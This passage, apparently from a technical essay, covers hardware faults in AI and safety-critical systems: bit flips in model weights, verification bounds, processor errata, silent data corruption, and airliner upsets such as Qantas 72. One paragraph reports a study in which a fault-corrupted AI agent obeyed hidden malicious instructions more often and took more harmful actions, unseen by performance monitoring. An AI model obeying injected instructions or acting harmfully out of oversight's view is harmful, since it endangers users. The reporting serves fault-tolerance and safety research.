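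Error-correcting memory would repair most single flips before they reached the model. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore injects only arithmetic errors. Huang and colleagues point out that some graphics processors and on-chip memories lack full error correction. They also flipped two bits in the same weight, and Phi's average score was 61.9%, compared with 64.0% after one flip.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped a growing fraction of the bits in models that write code. Up to a fraction of 10⁻⁹, or about 130 bits in a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, most corrupted answers were coherent but contained mistakes in logic. Above that fraction, every corrupted answer was gibberish. The lower error rates may be more dangerous, because a user would notice gibberish at once.

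### Models that act

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools). They flipped two random bits in one of a model's roughly 30 billion weights and left the fault in place for the whole task. The study covers 218 tasks and 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault.

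On smart-home tasks, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. In a second set of tasks, 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty runs, depending on the model, ended with the model repeating one token until it reached its limit, and no agent recovered from this. Agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls. In one model, 61.4% of calls were malformed, but Rubey and colleagues give no figure for fault-free runs, so it is unclear how many of these the faults caused.

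Some faults changed how the model behaved without making it less capable. One corrupted model obeyed malicious instructions hidden in its input 43% of the time, up from 31%, but completed 58% of its tasks, up from 56%. An operator who monitored only task performance would not have noticed. Rubey and colleagues picked this fault because it had already caused such a failure, so it doesn't show how common these faults are. Averaged over random faults, the rate of obeying hidden instructions hardly changed. In staged scenarios that tempt a model to do harm, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in one model and fell slightly in the other two. Rubey and colleagues say that separating such effects from ordinary variation needs more rigorous statistics.

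The usual error-correcting code would detect such a double flip, so the computer could stop and reload the weights. The results therefore apply mainly to memory with weaker protection, or to faults that bypass the code.

Software can also check for faults. Huang and colleagues had a model produce its first word twice and compared the results. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and increased the time to the first word by only 3.4%.

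### A few weights do most of the damage

Large networks survive most random faults but occasionally collapse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit flipped with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, giving up to 300,000 flips per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ruined it. Replaying individual flips from some of the ruined models showed that a single flip could reproduce the collapse.

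Damage is similarly concentrated in image classifiers. In one small network, *SANAI* (2026) traces it to the top 1% of weights. Protecting the layers that contain them, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95.0% even when 6% of the bits flipped. This result assumes that no errors occur in the rest of the network, which stores the check bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) considers an attacker who chooses up to ten flips. In one image classifier, accuracy fell by about 89% on average, and protecting 1% of the weights prevented this loss.

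Random injection is a poor way to find such weights. If one bit in a million were critical, engineers would need about 3 million random flips for a 95% chance of hitting one.

### Proofs that include the flips

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that the property holds for every input in X and for every network that results from flipping up to n bits in any one weight. They tested n = 1, 2 and 4.

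An 8-bit weight can have up to four flipped bits in 162 different ways, so a network with 129,900 weights has about 21 million versions with one altered weight. BFAVerifier checks these in groups. For example, if the stored weight is 85, a single flip can produce −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. The tool replaces the weight with ranges that contain these values and calculates limits on the network's outputs. If the limits stay inside Y, the weight is safe, whichever bit flips. If they do not, the weight may still be safe, because the ranges also contain values that no flip can produce. The tool then splits the ranges and tries again, and passes any unresolved weights to an exact but much slower solver.

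The largest networks they checked in full were digit recognisers with about 110,000 and 130,000 weights. Calculating the limits took 12 to 35 minutes per task on one graphics processor, and the exact solver had up to an hour. For the larger network, they proved the property in 296 of 360 tasks, found a flip that broke it in 10, and ran out of time on the other 54.

They also tested 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, using 55 combinations of network and safety property that a verifier had already proved for perfect hardware. Three values of n gave 165 tasks. BFAVerifier proved 14, ran out of time on 18, and found flips in a single weight that broke the property in the other 133.

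On average, between 98.0% and 99.9% of the aircraft networks' weights were safe, depending on the property. An assessor can therefore protect the remaining weights or calculate the chance that a fault hits one of them.

The method is far from practical for large models. At the time per weight needed for the digit recognisers, 8 billion weights would take about four years, and each calculation would be much slower in a larger network. The theorem also doesn't cover flipped activations. Zhang and colleagues consider floating-point networks so easy to break with chosen bit flips that attacking or testing them is more informative than trying to prove them safe.

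Another approach is to bound the average effect of random flips. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) proves a statistical limit on a network's expected error rate, using its measured error on test images when random bits in its weights are flipped. A simpler version works for any property. If engineers draw 10,000 random patterns of flips and the property holds under all of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 patterns in 10,000 break it. The method works for a network of any size, but it covers only the inputs they tested, unless they run a verifier on every altered copy. It also assumes that real flips follow the distribution they sampled.

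### Adding up the bound

Suppose a verifier has shown that a property survives flips in any one weight, except for a few weights that it could not clear. Then

P(property fails) ≤ P(more than k flips) + P(a flip pattern outside the proved set)

with k = 1. The second term covers single flips in the uncleared weights. Doubt about the proof itself adds its own term, as in any such argument.

Wen and colleagues quote a typical bit error rate of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected memory in data centres. If each of N bits is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of wrong bits is μ = Np, and

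P(more than one) = 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ) ≈ μ²/2 when μ is small

The table assumes that the weights are 8-bit and that the verifier failed to clear 0.1% of them. The smaller network is the size of Zhang and colleagues' digit recogniser. Nobody has a proof of this kind for the larger one.

| Weights | Bit error rate | Expected flips | P(more than one flip) | P(one flip, in an uncleared weight) | Bound |
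|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129,900 | 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 129,900 | 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 billion | 10⁻¹² | 0.064 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 8 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.64 | 0.14 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.14 |

In the small network, nearly all of the risk comes from the uncleared weights, so clearing or protecting them would lower the bound by a factor of hundreds. In the large network, the main risk is a second flip, so a better proof about single weights would hardly help. A proof about pairs of weights would help, but it would have to cover 8.4 billion pairs even in the small network.

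The error rates are the weakest input, because Wen and colleagues take them from another source and give no unit of time. If 10⁻¹² is the fraction of bits that are wrong at any moment, the bound applies whenever someone uses the model. If it is a rate per hour, flips accumulate, and after 1,000 hours the large model would contain about 64 of them unless someone reloaded the weights. Reloading a clean copy every six minutes would cut the chance of two flips occurring between reloads to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Error rates measured on fleets of accelerators would be a better basis for the bound than either reading.

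The assumption that bit flips are independent is also doubtful, because one particle can flip several bits. If 1% of faults hit two weights at once, the small network's bound at the lower error rate would rise about tenfold.

People can also flip bits in graphics memory deliberately, and *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that this cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. Error correction had been a sufficient defence, but *GPUThor* (2026) reports an attack that affects graphics processors with error correction switched on. The table's probabilities do not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker could aim for the 0.1% of weights that the proof does not cover.

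### Rounding is a different problem

A verified network can also violate its proven property on hardware that works perfectly. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round nearly every result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in double-precision arithmetic when the computer rounds down. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result depends on the order of operations, which may be unknown during verification.

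*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model's answers can change significantly with the number of requests it processes together, or with the number and version of its graphics processors. In models that reason step by step, a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

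Rounding belongs in the second term of the bound P(A fails) + P(V fails), because the hardware is behaving as its makers intended and the proof describes a slightly different computation. Like a design bug, rounding has no failure rate of its own. It causes a failure whenever an input is close enough to the edge of what the network can tolerate, and changing the graphics processor can move that edge.

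Rounding and bit flips need different kinds of proof. Rounding changes almost every value by a tiny amount, so its proof must hold when all the values change slightly at once. A flip changes one value by a large amount. To cover the flip from 85 to −43, a rounding proof would have to allow every weight in the layer to change by 128, which is more than the largest weight, and almost no property would hold under changes that large. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) makes the same distinction between random bit errors and small changes to all the weights.

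Using integer arithmetic throughout would remove the rounding gap, but storing only the weights as integers does not. Zhang and colleagues verified networks that convert their integer weights back to floating point before calculating, so they turned on an option in their tool that allows for rounding errors.

Rounding also makes faults harder to detect. If two graphics processors run the same model and their answers differ in the last few bits, the cause may be a fault or a different order of additions. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking computations done on someone else's hardware, therefore accepts any result within a set tolerance for each operation. A fault whose effect is smaller than the tolerance passes the check, so a safety argument that relied on it would need a proof that errors within the tolerance are harmless.

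## Design bugs and silently faulty chips found in the field

A bit flip disturbs a chip that was working, but some chips leave the factory already faulty. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a Google tool for testing processors, distinguishes logic bugs, which affect every chip of a design, from electrical defects, which affect one chip or a few. P(A fails) should account for both, though neither behaves like the random faults for which engineers normally quote a failure rate.

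### A bug in every copy

Processor makers publish the design bugs they know about as errata. Intel describes errata as design defects or errors that "may cause the product to deviate from published specifications". As with any design bug, an erratum's failure rate depends on how often the user's programs trigger it.

The Pentium division bug shows how widely estimates of such rates can differ. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The divider used a lookup table with a few missing entries, so 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel calculated that random numbers would hit a missing entry once in 9 billion divisions, and that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, assumed more divisions and numbers that were less random, and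 estimated one error every 24 days. These estimates equal about 4 FIT and 1.7 million FIT. The lower one is within the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows a whole steering system, and the higher one is 170,000 times that limit.

Some of Intel's Raptor Lake desktop processors, on sale from 2022, failed in a different way, becoming unstable after months of use. The engineer Gabriele Svelto describes the failures as seemingly random. Intel traced the problem to a clock circuit that aged quickly at high voltage and temperature, and found that its own microcode (updatable low-level instructions inside the chip) sometimes requested too much voltage. New microcode in 2024 reduced these requests but could not repair chips that had already aged.

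A design mistake present in every chip caused the failures, but the chips failed at different times depending on how their owners had used them. Engineers could estimate a failure rate for Raptor Lake from returned chips, though such a rate would make little sense for the division bug. The usual calculation assumes a constant rate, so an estimate from the first year would have been too low for the second.

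### The published errata

*RemembERR* is a database of every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Removing duplicates from the initial 2,563 entries left 1,128 distinct bugs, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Two researchers classified each bug independently and then settled their disagreements.

About half of the bugs (49%) need at least two different kinds of trigger at once. The most common triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state and power throttling. A test that varies one condition at a time would therefore miss nearly half of the published bugs. *ISAAC* (2025) gives an example from AMD's Zen 3 processors, in which a memory write that crosses a 4-kilobyte boundary can fail to raise a debugging signal when rare internal timing occurs. Verification teams can reach almost 100% coverage of a design without producing such a combination.

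Some bugs persisted across 11 processor generations. Intel suggests no workaround for 35.9% of its errata, and AMD suggests none for 28.1%. A workaround usually avoids triggering the bug but leaves it in the silicon. Svelto adds that makers can rarely repair a bug in the logic that limits a chip's speed, and that some microcode repairs work only if the computer loads them at startup.

### Estimating the bugs nobody has found

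An assessor can work around a published erratum, so the harder question is how many remain unpublished. One approach is to plot how many bugs have appeared over time and extend the curve. AMD (2025) lists the revisions to its errata guide for one processor family. The first edition came out in December 2022, a second added 15 errata five months later, and another added 23 in November 2025, 35 months after the first. Two standard curves from software reliability pass exactly through both points, with t in months:

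found by t = 39.4 × (1 − e^(−0.096t))

found by t = 14.6 × ln(1 + 0.36t)

The first curve levels off with between one and two errata left to find, while the second keeps rising and predicts about ten more in the next 35 months. AMD publishes errata in batches, so the publication dates only roughly show when the bugs were found. More frequent dates would improve the fit, but the two curves differ mainly in what they predict beyond the observed data.

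Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield proposed a way in the 1990s to turn a guess about the number of remaining bugs into a failure rate. Suppose a bug's trigger occurs at a rate φ. The probability that it stays hidden through T hours of use is e^(−φT), so its expected contribution to the future failure rate is φe^(−φT). This is largest when φ = 1/T, because a bug that fires more often would already have appeared and one that fires less often does little harm. For N bugs,

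failure rate ≤ N / (eT)

where e is 2.718. After 10⁸ hours of use, the first AMD curve's 1.4 remaining bugs give at most 5 FIT. The second curve's next ten give at most 37 FIT, and that curve predicts more after those. The 10 FIT steering budget lies between the two results.

The bound also assumes that engineers notice each bug the first time it fires and remove it, and that the chips' workload stays the same. A bug without a workaround violates the first assumption.

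Counting failure-free hours avoids guessing N but depends just as heavily on the conditions of use. Fudzilla's *AMD's Rome falls after 1,044 days of uptime* describes a bug that can hang a core of AMD's Rome server processors after 1,044 days without a restart, longer than the maker's validation cycle. If 10,000 servers restart every month, they accumulate 8.8 × 10⁷ hours in a year and never trigger the bug. Their operator could claim with 95% confidence a failure rate below about 34 FIT. That claim would be right for servers that restart monthly but useless to someone planning to leave a machine running for three years.

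ISO 26262 allows service history as evidence through a "proven in use" argument. At ASIL D, the incident rate must be below 1 FIT with 70% confidence, which requires 1.2 × 10⁹ hours without an observable incident. The manufacturer must also show that the part and its conditions of use have not changed in any way that matters. A popular chip can accumulate a billion hours, but counting only observable incidents weakens the argument, because a chip can produce wrong results that nobody notices.

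### Chips that give wrong answers silently

Silent data corruption is a wrong result from faulty hardware that no check reports. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) describes how engineers at Meta, then called Facebook, traced the disappearance of files from a database to core 59 of a single processor. That core always returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. The program treated the 0 as the size of an empty file and skipped the file. The machine's logs showed no errors, and the engineers had to reduce a 430,000-line program to 60 lines before they could identify the fault.

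*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls processor cores that silently compute wrong results "mercurial" and warns that a small change in code can cause a large change in reliability. Google found its first cases after a correct update to a low-level library made servers use some rare instructions more often. One faulty core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed the error when decrypting, so the data decrypted correctly on that core and came out as gibberish on any other. A program that checked its encryption by decrypting on the same core would have missed the error.

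Alibaba's figures are the most detailed for processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors over 32 months (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*). Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) examined 11 computing platforms across four generations at Google (*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*).

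| Fleet | Chips | How engineers found the faults | Rate of silently faulty chips | Faults they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Tests during live work and while machines are out of service | About 1 in 1,000 | Those that no test pattern triggers |
| Google, 2021 | Undisclosed | Investigation of wrong results, then testing | A few cores per several thousand machines | Those with no visible effect |
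| Alibaba | Over 1 million processors | 633 test programs from the chip maker | 3.61 in 10,000 | Some that need heat or several interacting threads |
| Google, 2025 | 11 platforms, undisclosed total | Tests, crash records and checks in software | About 1 in 1,000, from 0.3 to 1.9 by platform | Those outside the tests' reach, so the rate is a lower bound |

Meta uses two kinds of test for silent data corruption, and they find different faults. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares them. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reports that tests during live work would find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. The rest need longer tests, which each machine undergoes about every six months. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* adds that Meta attributes its silent error rate of 1 in 1,000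 to the silicon rather than to cosmic rays.

Alibaba's tests missed some faults because the processors weren't hot enough. One processor failed one test only above 59 °C, well within its normal range, and several days of testing below that temperature found no errors. Another processor produced errors less often after an update made the test software more efficient, which meant it heated the chip less.

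Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service. On one large Google platform, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines, later tests found 29%, and crash records and software checks found the other 59%. Alibaba counted only chips that its tests caught and the manufacturer then confirmed. If those tests caught 41% of the faulty chips, the same share as Google's tests, the true rate would be about 8.8 in 10,000, close to the figures from Meta and Google. The two companies' tests may well differ, so this is only a possible explanation for Alibaba's lower reported rate.

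Mitra and colleagues also describe tests that seemed thorough because they found fewer and fewer defective chips, until further testing uncovered many more. An assessor who fits a curve to discoveries of defective chips therefore faces the same problem as one who fits a curve to discoveries of errata.

### Accelerators and training runs

Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of AI training jobs on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. The checks covered 1% of the running time. Known defective accelerators had a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or about one every 1,100 hours. The median for defective ordinary processors under test was 820,000 per billion chip-hours.

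*Silent data corruption* reports that Meta recorded six silent data corruption events while training a model on 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, or roughly 290 FIT over about 21 million GPU-hours. If 1 in 1,000 of those GPUs had been defective and had erred at the median rate Google measured, they would have produced about 19 wrong results. The GPUs may have been better than Google's chips, or Meta may have missed two-thirds of the errors, but the count alone cannot show which.

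*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites Google's report that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Google replayed parts of the calculation to confirm suspected errors, which works only if the same inputs always give exactly the same outputs. It has not said how it first detected the suspected errors, so small errors could have been missed.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, ByteDance engineers report that the standard short test programs missed over 60% of the 23 defective GPUs they studied from a production cluster. They also report that some faults appeared only as the GPUs aged and that many depended on the data being processed. The sample includes only GPUs that had already caused enough trouble to be investigated, so it does not show how common defects are in the cluster.

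Simulation can help describe errors that operators do not see. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports three million simulator-hours of fault injection in a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU, which revealed the patterns of wrong bits that reach a program. These patterns are better than random single-bit flips as inputs for studies of how faults affect neural networks. An assessor can't tell from them how many GPUs are faulty.

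### Against the rates used in certification

A rate of 820,000 FIT for one chip in 1,000 averages 820 FIT per chip. The example car microcontroller had a raw rate of 300 FIT, and the handbook figures for a real automotive chip were 16 and 30 FIT. Data-centre processors are much larger than car chips, so some difference is expected. The car industry also tests its chips more heavily, and nobody has published a comparable study of car chips.

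The average is also misleading because no individual chip has a rate of 820 FIT. Nearly all have a rate near zero from this cause, and a few produce an error about once every 1,200 hours. The probability that a particular chip is defective, about 10⁻³, is a better figure. It plays the same role as Littlewood and Rushby's probability of imperfection. Engineers can estimate it from a sample of chips, but they cannot estimate the equivalent probability for a proof this way.

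Testing a chip reduces that probability only if the test could reveal its fault. A defective chip with the median error rate has about a 9% chance of passing 3,000 hours of checking. The half of defective chips with lower error rates are more likely to pass, and some may produce errors only at a temperature that the test never reaches.

Voting copes well with chips like these. If three computers each have a 10⁻³ chance of containing a defective processor, the chance that at least two do is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and two defective processors would still have to err at the same time to corrupt the result. But chips of the same type share some of the risk. Across the nine processor designs at Alibaba, the defect rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 in 10,000. With equal weight for each design, Eckhardt and Lee's formula for joint failure implies that two chips of the same type are about 1.8 times as likely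 to both be defective as the average rate suggests. This effect is much smaller than the 27-fold excess in Knight and Leveson's programs.

Running a calculation twice inside one chip gives weaker protection. In about half of Alibaba's faulty processors, the defect affected every core. Those cores usually failed the same tests, but at different rates. Comparing results from two of them would therefore catch many errors, though an assessor could not treat the cores as independent.

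### What certifiers ask about errata

Under the FAA's AC 20-152A and its European counterpart, an applicant should identify which of a commercial device's errata matter for the intended use and verify the measures that deal with them. AC 20-193 adds requirements for multicore processors, where programs on different cores compete for the same memory and caches and can delay one another. The applicant must identify these interference channels, show that every program still meets its deadlines when all the cores are busy, and plan how the equipment will detect and contain errors from the processor.

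Neither document calls for an estimate of the probability that the processor has an undiscovered bug, so that branch of the fault tree has no number. The manufacturer's list of errata can also go out of date. AMD added 23 of the errata in its guide almost three years after the first edition, and an aircraft design certified in between would have relied on a list without them.

### Proofs that reach the gates

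A proof can rule out many errata if it covers the processor as well as the program. CakeML is a programming language with a compiler that its developers have proved correct. In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Magnus Myreen and colleagues joined it to Silver, a simple processor that they had also verified. Their machine-checked theorem connects the source program to the behaviour of the processor's description in Verilog, a language for specifying circuits. Lööw later verified Lutsig, a tool that translates Verilog into a network of logic gates.

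A theorem of this kind would have ruled out the Pentium's missing table entries, because the faulty circuit would not have met a correct specification of division. It also removes the assumption Heiser warned about for seL4, that a chip's logic conforms to its published instruction set. Silver is far simpler than a commercial processor, though, and lacks most of the features involved in the listed errata. Chip makers with larger designs tend to prove individual blocks correct. Intel, for example, applied formal methods to its floating-point units after the division bug.

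The gate model treats each gate as a perfect switch and ignores temperature, voltage and age. It therefore leaves out all the causes of silent corruption listed by SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for computer architecture: chips that are defective from the start, chips that become defective with age, and differences in timing between chips. It also leaves out the failure of the Raptor Lake clock circuit, which had the right logic but wore out. Power management, which accounts for the most common triggers in *RemembERR*, is partly outside the model too, because correct gates may still misbehave while the voltage is changing.

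Suppose engineers had a flawless proof of a design down to its logic gates and installed a single unchecked processor with the defect rates in Google's fleet. The probability of a silent error over a ten-hour flight would be about 8 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 800 times aviation's target for a catastrophic failure. The engineers would still need redundancy to handle defective chips, because the proof rules out only design bugs.

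## Airliner upsets linked to corrupted data

Backup components protect an aircraft only if its software can identify which component is faulty. In both 2005 and 2008, an airliner pitched suddenly because its computers used bad data from one broken component, even though it had working backups. After another upset in 2025, Airbus told airlines to change the software or hardware of a flight-control computer on thousands of aircraft.

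### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Three data units supplied its flight-control computers with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers automatically push the nose down to prevent a stall.

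The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and reconstructs the accident in *In-flight upset* (2011). At 04:40:26 UTC, data unit 1 began sending occasional wrong values, or spikes, while the other two units worked normally. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below level, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes. The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 people had serious injuries. The pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

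For most measurements, the flight-control computers use the middle value of the three, so one bad unit has no influence. Angle of attack is an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can be wrong together and outvote the left one. Airbus therefore programmed the computers to average sensors 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

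- Every 40 milliseconds, the computers compare the three values. If one differs too much from the middle value for more than a second, they ignore its data unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differs too much from the middle value, they keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- At other times, they let the average change only gradually.

At the end of the 1.2 seconds, however, the computers took one fresh average without comparing the three values or limiting the change. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in a simulation with these angles:

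| Time since the spikes began | Angle from unit 1 | Angle the computers use | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Unit 1 disagrees with the others, so the computers hold the last good value |
| Before 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | The spike ends too soon for the computers to reject unit 1 |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 26° | Another spike is present when the holding period ends, and no check applies |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° | The limit on changes now delays the return to the correct value |

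The elevators moved by 10 degrees, four from stall protection and six from a mechanism that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. If the computers had used the middle value for angle of attack, as they did for other measurements, the angle would have stayed near 2.3° throughout.

The computers' internal checks did not prevent the pitch-down. As on the A320, each computer has command and monitoring channels with separately written programs, but both programs followed the same specification and both accepted the spike. The channels' clocks are not synchronised, so the programs accepted it at slightly different moments. This brief disagreement made the first computer give up control of the elevators, but only after the pitch-down had begun. The next computer to take over shut down for a similar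 reason. As on the AFTI-F16's 44th flight, computers dropped out although nothing inside them had broken. By the end of the second pitch-down, these losses had left the aircraft in a simpler control mode without stall protection, which helped to limit the elevator movement in that pitch-down to about six degrees.

### Correct code for the wrong requirement

Airbus wrote the functional requirements for the flight-control system in a formal graphical language, which let it generate much of the code automatically. The ATSB concluded that the pitch-down commands were consistent with the system's operating logic. As with the monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, a proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded but would not have prevented the pitch-down.

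Airbus had required that the aircraft behave acceptably if one of the three angles "ran away", meaning that it kept rising or falling, and the filter met that requirement. Airbus had also considered two units failing together in the same way, and judged this extremely improbable. The pattern that caused the accident needed only one faulty unit, and it went unnoticed in peer reviews, simulations, flight tests and a safety assessment of more than 2,000 pages. The ATSB found that Airbus's design and validation work did not fully consider the effects of frequent spikes from one unit.

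A stronger theorem might have exposed the gap. It would state that whenever two of the three units are right, the angle that the computers use stays close to the true one, whatever the third unit sends. Langley's proofs likewise allowed a faulty processor to send anything. At one sample every 40 milliseconds, the holding period lasts 30 samples, so a model checker could find a counterexample about 31 samples long, which is a small search for a filter of this size. But someone would first have had to write a fault model in which a unit could send a wrong value, recover and send another, with every value marked as valid.

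Airbus's revised filter has no 1.2-second holding period. According to the ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm*, it also checks each angle for oscillation and rejects the data unit for the rest of the flight if it detects a problem.

### The search for a trigger

Many of the spikes arose when the data unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, as if it had sent an altitude labeled as an angle. The unit's built-in tests were not designed to catch this, and it sent the spikes in its air data as valid. The fault continued until someone switched the unit off. When power returned, the unit worked normally.

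The ATSB never found the exact mechanism. It considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval communications station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle striking a chip in the processor module, but the ATSB said it had insufficient evidence to decide whether this was the cause.

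The ATSB's *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) susceptibility to single event effects* states that this model of unit had a "demonstrated susceptibility" to particle strikes, although its makers had followed normal industry practice and its overall fault rates were within the design objectives. A strike would be consistent with a fault that disappeared when the unit restarted, but it would not by itself explain why the same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The ATSB's best explanation therefore combines a rare trigger with a marginal hardware weakness that probably only a small number of units shared.

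### How rare the failure was

The same failure occurred a third time in December 2008, in a different unit on another Qantas A330. Of the three failures, only the one on Qantas 72 caused an upset. Three failures in 128 million hours of unit operation is a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 23 FIT. As with Google's defective processors, few individual units have a failure rate close to the average. At the average rate, a unit flying 4,000 hours a year would fail this way about once in 10,000 years, but the Qantas 72 unit did so twice in 25 months.

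The ATSB counted one such upset in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It classed the accident as "hazardous", for which the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and concluded that the design was within the certification requirements. One event is weak evidence for that, since the rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, which is above the limit.

The conclusion also depends on how the accident was classified. If it had counted as "catastrophic", the observed rate would have been 36 times the limit, and the design would also have broken the rule against single failures. The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely because the computers could not have issued such commands close to the ground. Below 500 feet, stall protection acts only if the angle of attack stays high for two seconds, and the computers reject a data unit whose spike lasts more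 than one second. The other mechanism works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up.

The hardware failed at an acceptable rate, but the failure still injured more than a third of the people on board. The fault model omitted this failure, which weakened the requirement based on it and meant that no earlier calculation could have included the 23 FIT.

### The Boeing 777 near Perth

The upset on 1 August 2005 began in a similar data unit from another manufacturer. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur. Its displays showed overspeed and low-speed warnings at the same time. The nose then pitched up, the aircraft climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots returned to Perth and landed safely.

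The unit contained six accelerometers, so that it could lose some and keep working. The failure took four years to develop:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one produced high values. The unit correctly stopped using it.
2. Each time the aircraft's electrical power was switched off and on, the unit restarted. Its software did not check the stored record of failed parts when it did so.
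3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it but started using accelerometer 5 again.

The software error had been in the unit since its original certification. In one early version, other functions happened to suppress its effect. A revision in December 1998, meant to make the units easier to repair, removed that protection. Certification tests missed the error because none combined a high-reading accelerometer, a restart and a second failure.

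Here, unlike on Qantas 72, the natural theorem would have been enough to expose the error. The designers clearly intended that the unit should not use an accelerometer already identified as broken, and an attempt to prove that property would have failed if the model of the unit included restarts. In terms of the bound P(A fails) + P(V fails), the hardware stayed within what the design was supposed to survive, since two of six accelerometers had failed. The mistake was in the software that managed the spares. The usual fault tree has no branch for a failed part that returns to service.

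According to the ATSB, Boeing's flight computers prevented a more severe upset by comparing the unit's output with that of a separate backup unit and using a middle value. Boeing's engineers had considered this function unnecessary because early analysis had indicated that such bad outputs could not occur, but they kept it.

The FAA ordered airlines to return to the early software version within a month of the upset. The manufacturer took until November to release a corrected version.

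### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

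The investigation soon turned to the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC). The elevators are hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons are surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. The ELAC moves both in response to commands from the pilots or autopilot. An A320 has two ELACs. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if it fails. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that the airline replaced ELAC 2 after the flight. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, probably while one ELAC was taking over from the other.

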